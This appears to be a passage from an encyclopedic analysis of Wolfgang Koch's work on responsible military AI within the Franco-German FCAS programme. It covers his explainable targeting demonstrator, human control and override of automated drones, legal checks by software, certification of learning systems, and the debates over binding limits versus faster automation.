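- **A closer view.** The operator can enlarge the image and see which parts of the vehicle led the software to its classification.
- **The evidence from each sensor.** The operator can add further data sources, see how confident the system is in each type of sensor and find out which one tipped the balance towards "hostile".
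- **A check of the rules of engagement.** The software tests those rules that engineers can express as fixed procedures, and the operator confirms the result.

The sensor display comes directly from fusion research. If a camera gives weak evidence that a truck is an SA-22 and a radio receiver gives strong evidence, the combined probability may be high. But the operator needs to know that this probability depends mostly on the receiver, which an enemy decoy might have deceived.

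Drawing on comments by the lawyer Tassilo Singer, Koch thought engineers could translate many tactical rules into software if the rules had measurable criteria. Military reporting already attaches numbers to some words, such as "probable" for anything above 90 per cent. A program could use such a threshold to block an automated attack on a doubtful target. Koch noted that the threshold might also imply that a certain number of attacks on civilians was acceptable. He did not think software could judge proportionality, the rule against excessive harm, and left such judgements to people.

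FKIE had promised the first tangible results by the end of 2021. The panel discussed the scenario and the simulator concept in October 2021, but Koch's June 2022 paper still presented the demonstrator as a proposal. Version 1.0 followed in October 2022 and version 2.0 in March 2023.

By then the discussion centred on object recognition. According to the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023), participants asked whether an AI system must understand a legal rule or only produce results that comply with it. Someone cited the Patriot air defence system, which had used highly automated functions for 30 years without raising significant questions. People still performed its ethically and legally critical functions, and participants asked which functions people should keep in FCAS.

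FKIE's demonstrator is a working simulation that explains the AI's classifications to the user. Its status in 2024 is less certain, as there is no clear public record of a version after 2.0. There also appear to be no published results from user trials, which could measure how often operators accept a wrong classification and whether the explanations help them notice the error. So far, the demonstrator shows how an interface can present uncertainty, but not whether this leads to better decisions.

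Koch (2024) raised the subject again in *Information Fusion for Defence* with an opinion piece "meant to be somewhat provocative", which he hoped would start a discussion in the international fusion community.

### The study of AI sovereignty

Koch was later one of eleven contributors to *KI-Souveränität der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2026), a study of how far Germany can control the AI on which its defence depends. The German armed forces' universities in Hamburg and Munich prepared the study at the defence ministry's request. Other contributors came from the ministry, another Fraunhofer institute and the IT company BWI.

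The study defines AI sovereignty as the ability to develop, provide, regulate and use AI systems securely and on one's own terms, and to switch them off if necessary. It divides military AI into services, such as data fusion, and examines the chain of suppliers and skills behind each. The contributors compared the current and desired degrees of sovereignty for every step.

Their recommendations cover hardware, software, staff and AI models. They called for a self-sufficient semiconductor supply chain in Germany or Europe, a national robotics industry and common standards that would let the armed forces replace one supplier's components with another's. For large language models, they proposed supporting European developers in the short term and building a national ability to train models from scratch in the long term. They acknowledged that this would take a great deal of computing power,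 data and staff, and that the models might soon be out of date.

Koch told Dickmann that full sovereignty was "barely achievable" because hardly anyone except the United States and China had the resources for it. He said the realistic aim was partial sovereignty in critical areas. In his view, this requires the armed forces to understand how their algorithms work, control the data behind them and maintain the systems themselves. Otherwise they might plan missions with a generative model whose internal logic and data history they cannot inspect.

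### After the joint fighter

Germany and France dropped the fighter jet at the center of FCAS in June 2026. In *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026), two German officials said that Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron saw no prospect of ending months of deadlock over the €100 billion project. Airbus and Dassault had fought over control, and the two countries wanted different aircraft. Merz said Germany did not need a jet that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier.

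Officials said the networked core would remain. Two days later Merz presented the combat cloud as a central Franco-German project for the future, covering land, sea and space as well as air (Tran, *From Fighter to Cloud*, 2026). Janes reported that joint work would continue on all six remaining parts of the common weapon system, including the drones and sensors.

In *The Restructuring of FCAS*, Archambault (2026) called talk of such a continuation "illusory". Cooperation on the cloud and sensors had apparently gone well, but the next stage depended on the fighter's design, and existing contracts had expired or were about to. He thought any further work would need new objectives and possibly new teams. In *Perspektiven und Zukunft des Future Combat Air System*, a parliamentary question from the far-right AfD in August, Zerbin and Nolte (2026) still asked the government which parts would continue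 and with which countries.

Germany has meanwhile looked for another fighter. Airbus and seven other companies formed an alliance to build one, and by early November the defence minister was pressing for a quick decision on whether Germany could join the British, Italian and Japanese programme, according to Großwald's *Signal No. 181 · GCAP* (2026).

The expert panel seems to have stopped meeting long before the fighter was cancelled. In May 2026, FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System* still listed 16 experts, with Koch and Keisinger as contacts, but its newest dated item was the record of the March 2023 meeting. Neither founder appears to have announced that the panel had ended.

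Much of its work does not depend on the joint fighter. The demonstrator's user operates a drone's sensors, a task that would remain if the drones and combat cloud went ahead without it. But in 2020 Keisinger and Koch linked the principle of human control to the crewed aircraft at the centre of FCAS. Without that aircraft, the network's designers would have to decide again where the responsible person sits and what that person can see and stop.

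## His view of responsible military AI and the objections to it

Koch's position on military AI starts from a distinction between persons and machines. Koch (2024) describes two kinds of software that assist a commander. "Cognitive engines" fuse data into a picture of the situation, and "volitive engines" turn the commander's overall decision into long chains of automatic commands. For example, if a commander decides to search a valley for air defences, a volitive engine could work out which drone flies where and when each sensor switches on. Such software works much faster than people, but Koch holds that only persons perceive intelligently and act autonomously, because only they can freely choose an aim.

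He therefore dislikes the term "autonomous weapon", which the International Committee of the Red Cross uses for weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. Koch and the retired air force general Ansgar Rieks were interviewed in 2024 for Ethics and Armed Forces (*If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*), and Koch asked whether a coffee machine was autonomous because it made coffee unaided. He prefers the terms partial and full automation. This leaves the practical dispute open, because a drone that Koch would call fully automated could still meet the Red Cross definition.

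In his 2022 paper, Koch traced the word "responsibility" to the courtroom, where a person must respond to a judge's questions. Because a machine cannot do this, he concluded that every system needs a distinct "somebody" who answers for it. In *Who Decides What to Do?* (2024), Koch and Matter also reserve responsibility for humans, who have the capacity for freedom, and extend it to a system's design, deployment and consequences. Designers can tell from this whom to hold responsible, but that person also needs enough knowledge and time to make a real decision.

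### Soldierly dignity and three tests

Koch bases his ethics on "soldierly dignity", which he says has rarely been discussed in this context. Article 1 of the German constitution declares human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. Koch stresses that this includes the dignity of hostile soldiers. He notes that even during the Cold War, West German military documents referred to "opponents" to fight, not "enemies" to destroy.

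Koch's main authority is Wolf von Baudissin (1907–1993), the general who shaped the ethos of the Bundeswehr, Germany's post-war armed forces. Baudissin wanted soldiers to remain citizens in uniform, and warned that without moral commitment a soldier could become a "mere functionary of violence". He also welcomed automation, writing in 1957 that it would free people for work better suited to human beings. Koch draws on both ideas. He wants software to take over routine work so that soldiers have time to judge, and he does not want them to confirm its recommendations out of blind trust.

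Koch also thinks that distance from the enemy can protect a soldier's dignity, because troops who rarely meet their opponents are unlikely to turn into a violent mob. This is a reasonable point about atrocities committed in anger or fear, but it does not address the danger that an operator may kill too readily when the target is only a symbol on a screen.

Koch applies three tests to turn dignity into design requirements. The first is what the law and the rules of engagement require, which he treats as binding in every case. The second is what the mission must achieve, because he regards success as a moral good too. The third is what a virtuous soldier would do. Koch linked these tests to Kant's ethics of duty, to utilitarianism and to virtue ethics in his slides for the panel's March 2023 meeting, *Value-Based Engineering und Standardisierung von KI im Bereich Verteidigung*.

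Suppose a drone finds an air defence battery beside an occupied farmhouse. The first test is the law, which forbids the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the attack is lawful, the second test is what the battery could do if it survives, and the third is whether a prudent and brave soldier would accept more risk and wait for a clearer shot. Koch gives no formula for weighing the second test against the third, and says that such tests typically lead to dilemmas.

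### Conclusions from the demonstrator

Koch's 2024 essay lists seven observations from the continuing discussions about the panel's simulator. He considers AI-based fusion indispensable for a reliable picture of the situation, but calls full explainability an apparently "unfulfillable promise". Developers can at best turn a black box into a grey one. In the interview he compared the user to a hunter, who does not know exactly what goes on in his dog's mind but has trained it and knows how to use it. The comparison helps up to a point, but a software update can change a program's behaviour overnight, and an enemy will look for ways to deceive it.

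Koch wants the system to check instantly which options are lawful and to warn a soldier who chooses an unlawful one. It should also estimate the likely consequences of each option and show how uncertain they are. Beforehand, soldiers would practise with biased or partly opaque systems in a simulated copy of the mission that confronts them with ethical dilemmas.

Koch also concludes that some combat decisions must be automatic. In these cases, people outside the cockpit decide in advance how to design the system and whether to use it, and they take responsibility for both decisions. They resolve the ethical trade-offs by setting the system's parameters before the mission. The operator must still be able to overrule the system in a particular situation.

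His main thesis, based on these observations, is that engineers can create the technical conditions for using partly and fully automated drones responsibly within FCAS. He expects such drones to pose considerably less risk to noncombatants and deployed soldiers than alternative weapons. He points out that armed forces have long used "fire-and-forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target after launch, and asks whether more intelligent weapons should replace them.

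The comparison with existing weapons is Koch's best argument, because a drone that can recognise a bus and break off an attack may be safer than a missile that can't, but he gives no measurements to support it. Total harm also depends on how often forces use a weapon. If a new drone halves the civilian harm per attack but leads commanders to attack three times as often, total harm rises by 50 per cent. Koch himself warns that developers could just as well produce irresponsible drones.

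### The case for binding limits

Advocates of binding limits want rules that apply regardless of how a manufacturer or government judges its own design. Catherine Connolly argued for a legally binding instrument in the same issue of *Ethics and Armed Forces* as Koch's interview. The AI researcher Jutta Weber called for clear limits on AI weapons in Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Expertin* (2026). Fersen (2026) goes further in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, arguing that humans alone should control the whole chain of military force. The FCAS panel's list of experts gives no individual positions, so it does not show whether any member agreed.

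Some of Koch's concessions strengthen their case. He accepts that software cannot judge proportionality. A weapon that attacks without a person judging this at the time must therefore rely on an earlier human judgement, which may be out of date. He also accepts that others may build irresponsible systems. Ethics by design does not restrain them, whereas a treaty could bind both Germany and its opponents and reduce the pressure on each side to automate in case the other does.

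Koch rejects proposals to ban military AI "regardless of what is happening in reality". In the interview he argued that forces without superior technology lose the ability to act ethically, and Rieks added that opponents would use AI even if Germany banned it. This is a serious objection to a ban that only one side obeys, but a weaker one to a treaty that both sides accept. Inspectors would struggle to verify such a treaty, however, because a software update could allow a drone that had needed a person's approval for each attack to attack without it.

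No such treaty exists yet. In September 2026 the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons agreed on a text about autonomous weapons, but it is not binding. According to Fersen, the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording until the last night. Nicole van Rooijen, head of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, said that in the final hours negotiators had considerably weakened three years of work, including the protection of civilians. In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, Marxsen (2026) wants Germany to press for international regulation and notes that relevant human control, the central idea in the debate, still needs a more precise definition.

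### The case for speed

Other critics think the existing principles do too little to make the Bundeswehr effective. Zowislo-Grünewald, Beitzinger and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 53 German and Estonian participants for *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz*, published by the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, which is close to Germany's Christian Democrats. They write that ethics by design, human command and two technical principles fall short because they take too little account of conditions inside the Bundeswehr. They complain of slow decisions, fragmented data and excessive caution.

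They propose automating the "decide" and "act" steps of the OODA loop, the military decision cycle. Within a fixed zone, or "engagement box", systems would in principle operate and decide on their own, although people could step in. This would make the systems faster and less vulnerable to jamming, and let one operator control many drones. If 20 drones each need one decision a minute and each decision takes the operator ten seconds, every minute of flight requires 200 seconds of the operator's time. The operator can therefore properly supervise only six drones, while an opponent who leaves these decisions to software can use all 20.

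Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues disagree with Koch less than it first appears. Like him, they want an ethics board, audit trails, a human power to override and ethics by design in technical specifications. They also propose a counterpart to the Hippocratic Oath for military AI, an analogy Koch had explored in 2022. Koch thanked one of the paper's four writers, the sociologist Dierk Spreen, at that time for discussing ethical design with him.

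The main difference is that Koch treats assistance to a person as the normal case and accepts automatic decisions under certain circumstances, whereas Zowislo-Grünewald and colleagues make independent decisions the rule inside the zone. They also want to question the precautionary principle, which favours restraint when risks are uncertain. Koch wrote in 2022 that the military use of technically uncontrollable technology was "immoral per se", so he would presumably require proof that the technology could be controlled before such a zone came into use.

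### Can people decide in advance?

Koch's main example of an advance decision is a frigate under attack by missiles that fly just above the sea. If the ship's radar is 20 metres above the water and the missile flies at five metres, the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, it then arrives in about a minute and a half. The commander deliberately switches on the ship's defences, which then assess the threat and assign weapons automatically. Koch notes that no commander would switch them on when arriving at Kiel's annual sailing festival. He concludes that responsibility lies with the people who use, build and design the system.

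The example works well because the commander knows the surroundings, and few civilian objects resemble a fast missile just above the waves. Suppose instead that a drone is searching for military trucks over land, and a commander confirms that a zone ten kilometres across contains no civilian traffic and authorises attacks there. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can cross the zone in ten minutes, so after an hour the drone may be acting on an outdated judgement.

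*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the Bundestag's research service, sets out criteria for effective control. People must understand the system, be able to predict its behaviour, monitor it, intervene effectively and bear attributable responsibility. Parameters set in advance can help with prediction and responsibility, but they cannot replace monitoring or intervention if the situation changes.

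Koch raised a further difficulty himself. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a rule that would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. He saw the rule as an attempt to relieve the pilot of the decision, and the judgment as a ban on turning such decisions into algorithms. That case involved innocent passengers, so it does not settle whether software may attack an enemy battery. But it shows that the constitution on which Koch bases soldierly dignity may also limit what people can decide by rule in advance.

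Setting a parameter before a mission can therefore count as a human decision if the person setting it understands what it permits and the relevant facts are unlikely to change. An authorisation for land targets would need to be narrow and expire quickly. So Koch's argument is convincing for defence against missiles at sea, but much less convincing for long searches where civilians move about.

### Can an operator override the system?

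With an override, the system may wait for the operator's approval, or it may attack unless the operator stops it. The difference matters most when time is short. If the operator needs eight seconds to examine an image, an SA-22 that has acquired the drone can fire before the operator is done. A system that waits for approval may therefore lose the drone, while one that does not wait will attack before the operator has finished examining the image.

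Koch observes that uncrewed aircraft remove at least part of the problem of self-protection. This weakens the case for automatic attacks in some situations, because a commander may prefer to lose a drone rather than risk hitting a civilian truck, but the case becomes stronger again when the drone is protecting a pilot.

A broken data link can prevent people from overriding a machine. Rieks, who wants people always to be able to do so, said electronic warfare made a reliable connection uncertain and a pilot's experience crucial. Without the joint fighter there may be no pilot, and even one nearby would need a working link to stop a drone.

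The operator must also recognise when to intervene, because overriding a machine can correct its error or introduce a human one. Rieks cited the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009, when the pilot chose a course he thought the machine would almost certainly have rejected. He also cited the mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002, which he said the aircraft's warning systems would have prevented if a controller under great pressure had not intervened.

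Rieks reported that the air force had successfully tested AI in operational planning, and that operators said they would always have made the same choice as the software. He did not say how many operators or decisions were involved. The operators' agreement could mean that the advice was good, that they deferred to it, or that the software had learned the air force's habits from its exercises. A better test would give some operators deliberately wrong advice and compare their decisions with those of operators who had no AI. The demonstrator would be suitable for this test.

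Koch recognises the danger of passive supervision. His 2023 slides include a warning from Verena Nitsch of RWTH Aachen about people who remain responsible after automation has eroded their skills. His remedies are training and a display that shows uncertainty. The display could help operators choose what to check. Suppose five of 100 proposed attacks are wrong and the operator has time to check only 20. Checking at random finds one error on average. If four of the errors are among the 20 cases the software marks as least certain, the operator can find all four. This fails when a decoy causes the software to assign high certainty to a wrong attack.

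### Can software apply the law?

In the 2024 interview, Koch said that algorithms could already determine what complied with the law and the rules of engagement. His 2022 paper was more cautious, because it separated measurable rules from those that require people to weigh values. Checking a ban on attacks within 500 metres of a hospital, for example, takes only a map and an accurate position, but judging whether civilian harm would be "excessive" requires weighing lives against military advantage, which have no common unit.

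Even a measurable rule depends on the quality of the data. Koch gave the example of a threshold that might imply accepting two attacks on civilians in every 100. If the system's probabilities are accurate and average 98 per cent, two of 100 attacks will hit the wrong target. If enemy deception lowers the true figure to 90 per cent, ten will, even though the software has followed its rule every time. People must decide whether either result is acceptable before they choose the threshold.

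Koch proposed starting with assistants that check the simple rules and leave the complex ones to a person, then letting software take over more as operators learn to trust it. This order is sensible for decision support, but it conflicts with his conclusion that some attacks must be automatic, because nobody may be available to apply the complex rules during those attacks. The two positions are consistent only if a person can judge proportionality in advance for every attack the system might make.

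His views on how tightly to restrict the software show a similar tension. In 2022 he described building a "box" of legal rules and thresholds around automated weapons. Two years later he said that such a box might have prevented an AI from playing the unexpected move that won a game of Go, and that developers had to let AI "off the leash", especially in drone swarms. In Go, however, the rules already exclude illegal moves, and a surprising move harms nobody. Rieks replied that a limiting box was the only way to reconcile unpredictable software with aviation safety rules.

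### Approving systems that learn

A learned model is difficult to approve because it has no complete specification for an inspector to test it against. In his 2023 slides, Koch explained that programmers can test small units of ordinary software separately, but have no equivalent practice for training data. He concluded that certification must apply mainly to the whole development process. He also rejected "end-to-end" systems, in which one model does everything, because inspectors need to assess individual functions.

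In June 2026 Koch told Dickmann how an authority might approve a system whose behaviour nobody can prove in advance. He would extend the V-model, a standard method that pairs each design stage with a testing stage, to cover data from beginning to end. This extension includes his demand for traceable and protected training data. A legal framework could then permit the system's use if it clearly defined who was responsible for what.

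If a model mistook fire engines for missile launchers, traceable data would help investigators find the images that caused the error and the people who had approved them. But even a carefully documented collection might lack an important situation, such as a launcher under a tarpaulin. Testing also has limits. Engineers need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, and they may have to start again after a major update. Koch's 2022 paper therefore also called for simulations, real-life tests and objective audits by third parties.

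Independent audits would also meet the objection that the FCAS panel was not independent of the project. Its two organisers both worked on FCAS, and its published list of experts included Bruno Fichefeux, head of FCAS at Airbus. Such a group has the technical knowledge to improve a design, but its organisers had little reason to ask whether anyone should build the system at all. The engineering standard Koch presented in 2023 includes a willingness to give up an investment on ethical grounds, but the panel had no power to stop FCAS, and its published work concentrated on how to build it responsibly. Its judgements are therefore useful as design advice but cannot replace a decision by an outside authority.

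### Bundeswehr policy in 2026

The defence ministry's official principle is close to Koch's. Bundeswehr (2026) summarises the ministry's AI strategy as leaving the important decisions to people, with AI in support. But Eckert (2026), in *Autonome Waffen*, reports that the government considers the use of weapons without human action possible in principle and has sought more freedom for such weapons internationally. Koch's theory is compatible with both positions, because he counts an earlier decision to activate a system as a human one. Supporters of a ban would see the second position as an exception that makes the first meaningless.

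The armed forces are also under pressure to move faster. The army chief, Christian Freuding, described plans, drawing on Ukraine's experience, to analyse battlefield data faster than people can (Siebold 2026, *German army eyes AI tools to expedite wartime decision-making*). The Bundeswehr wants open software architectures in all future arms orders so that it can add AI to weapons more quickly (n-tv 2026, *Bundeswehr will Waffensysteme mit KI aufrüsten können*). Frequent updates would help it respond to new threats, but each could alter the behaviour that an authority had approved. Koch's proposal would therefore need rules on which changes require new tests and who may return an updated weapon to service.
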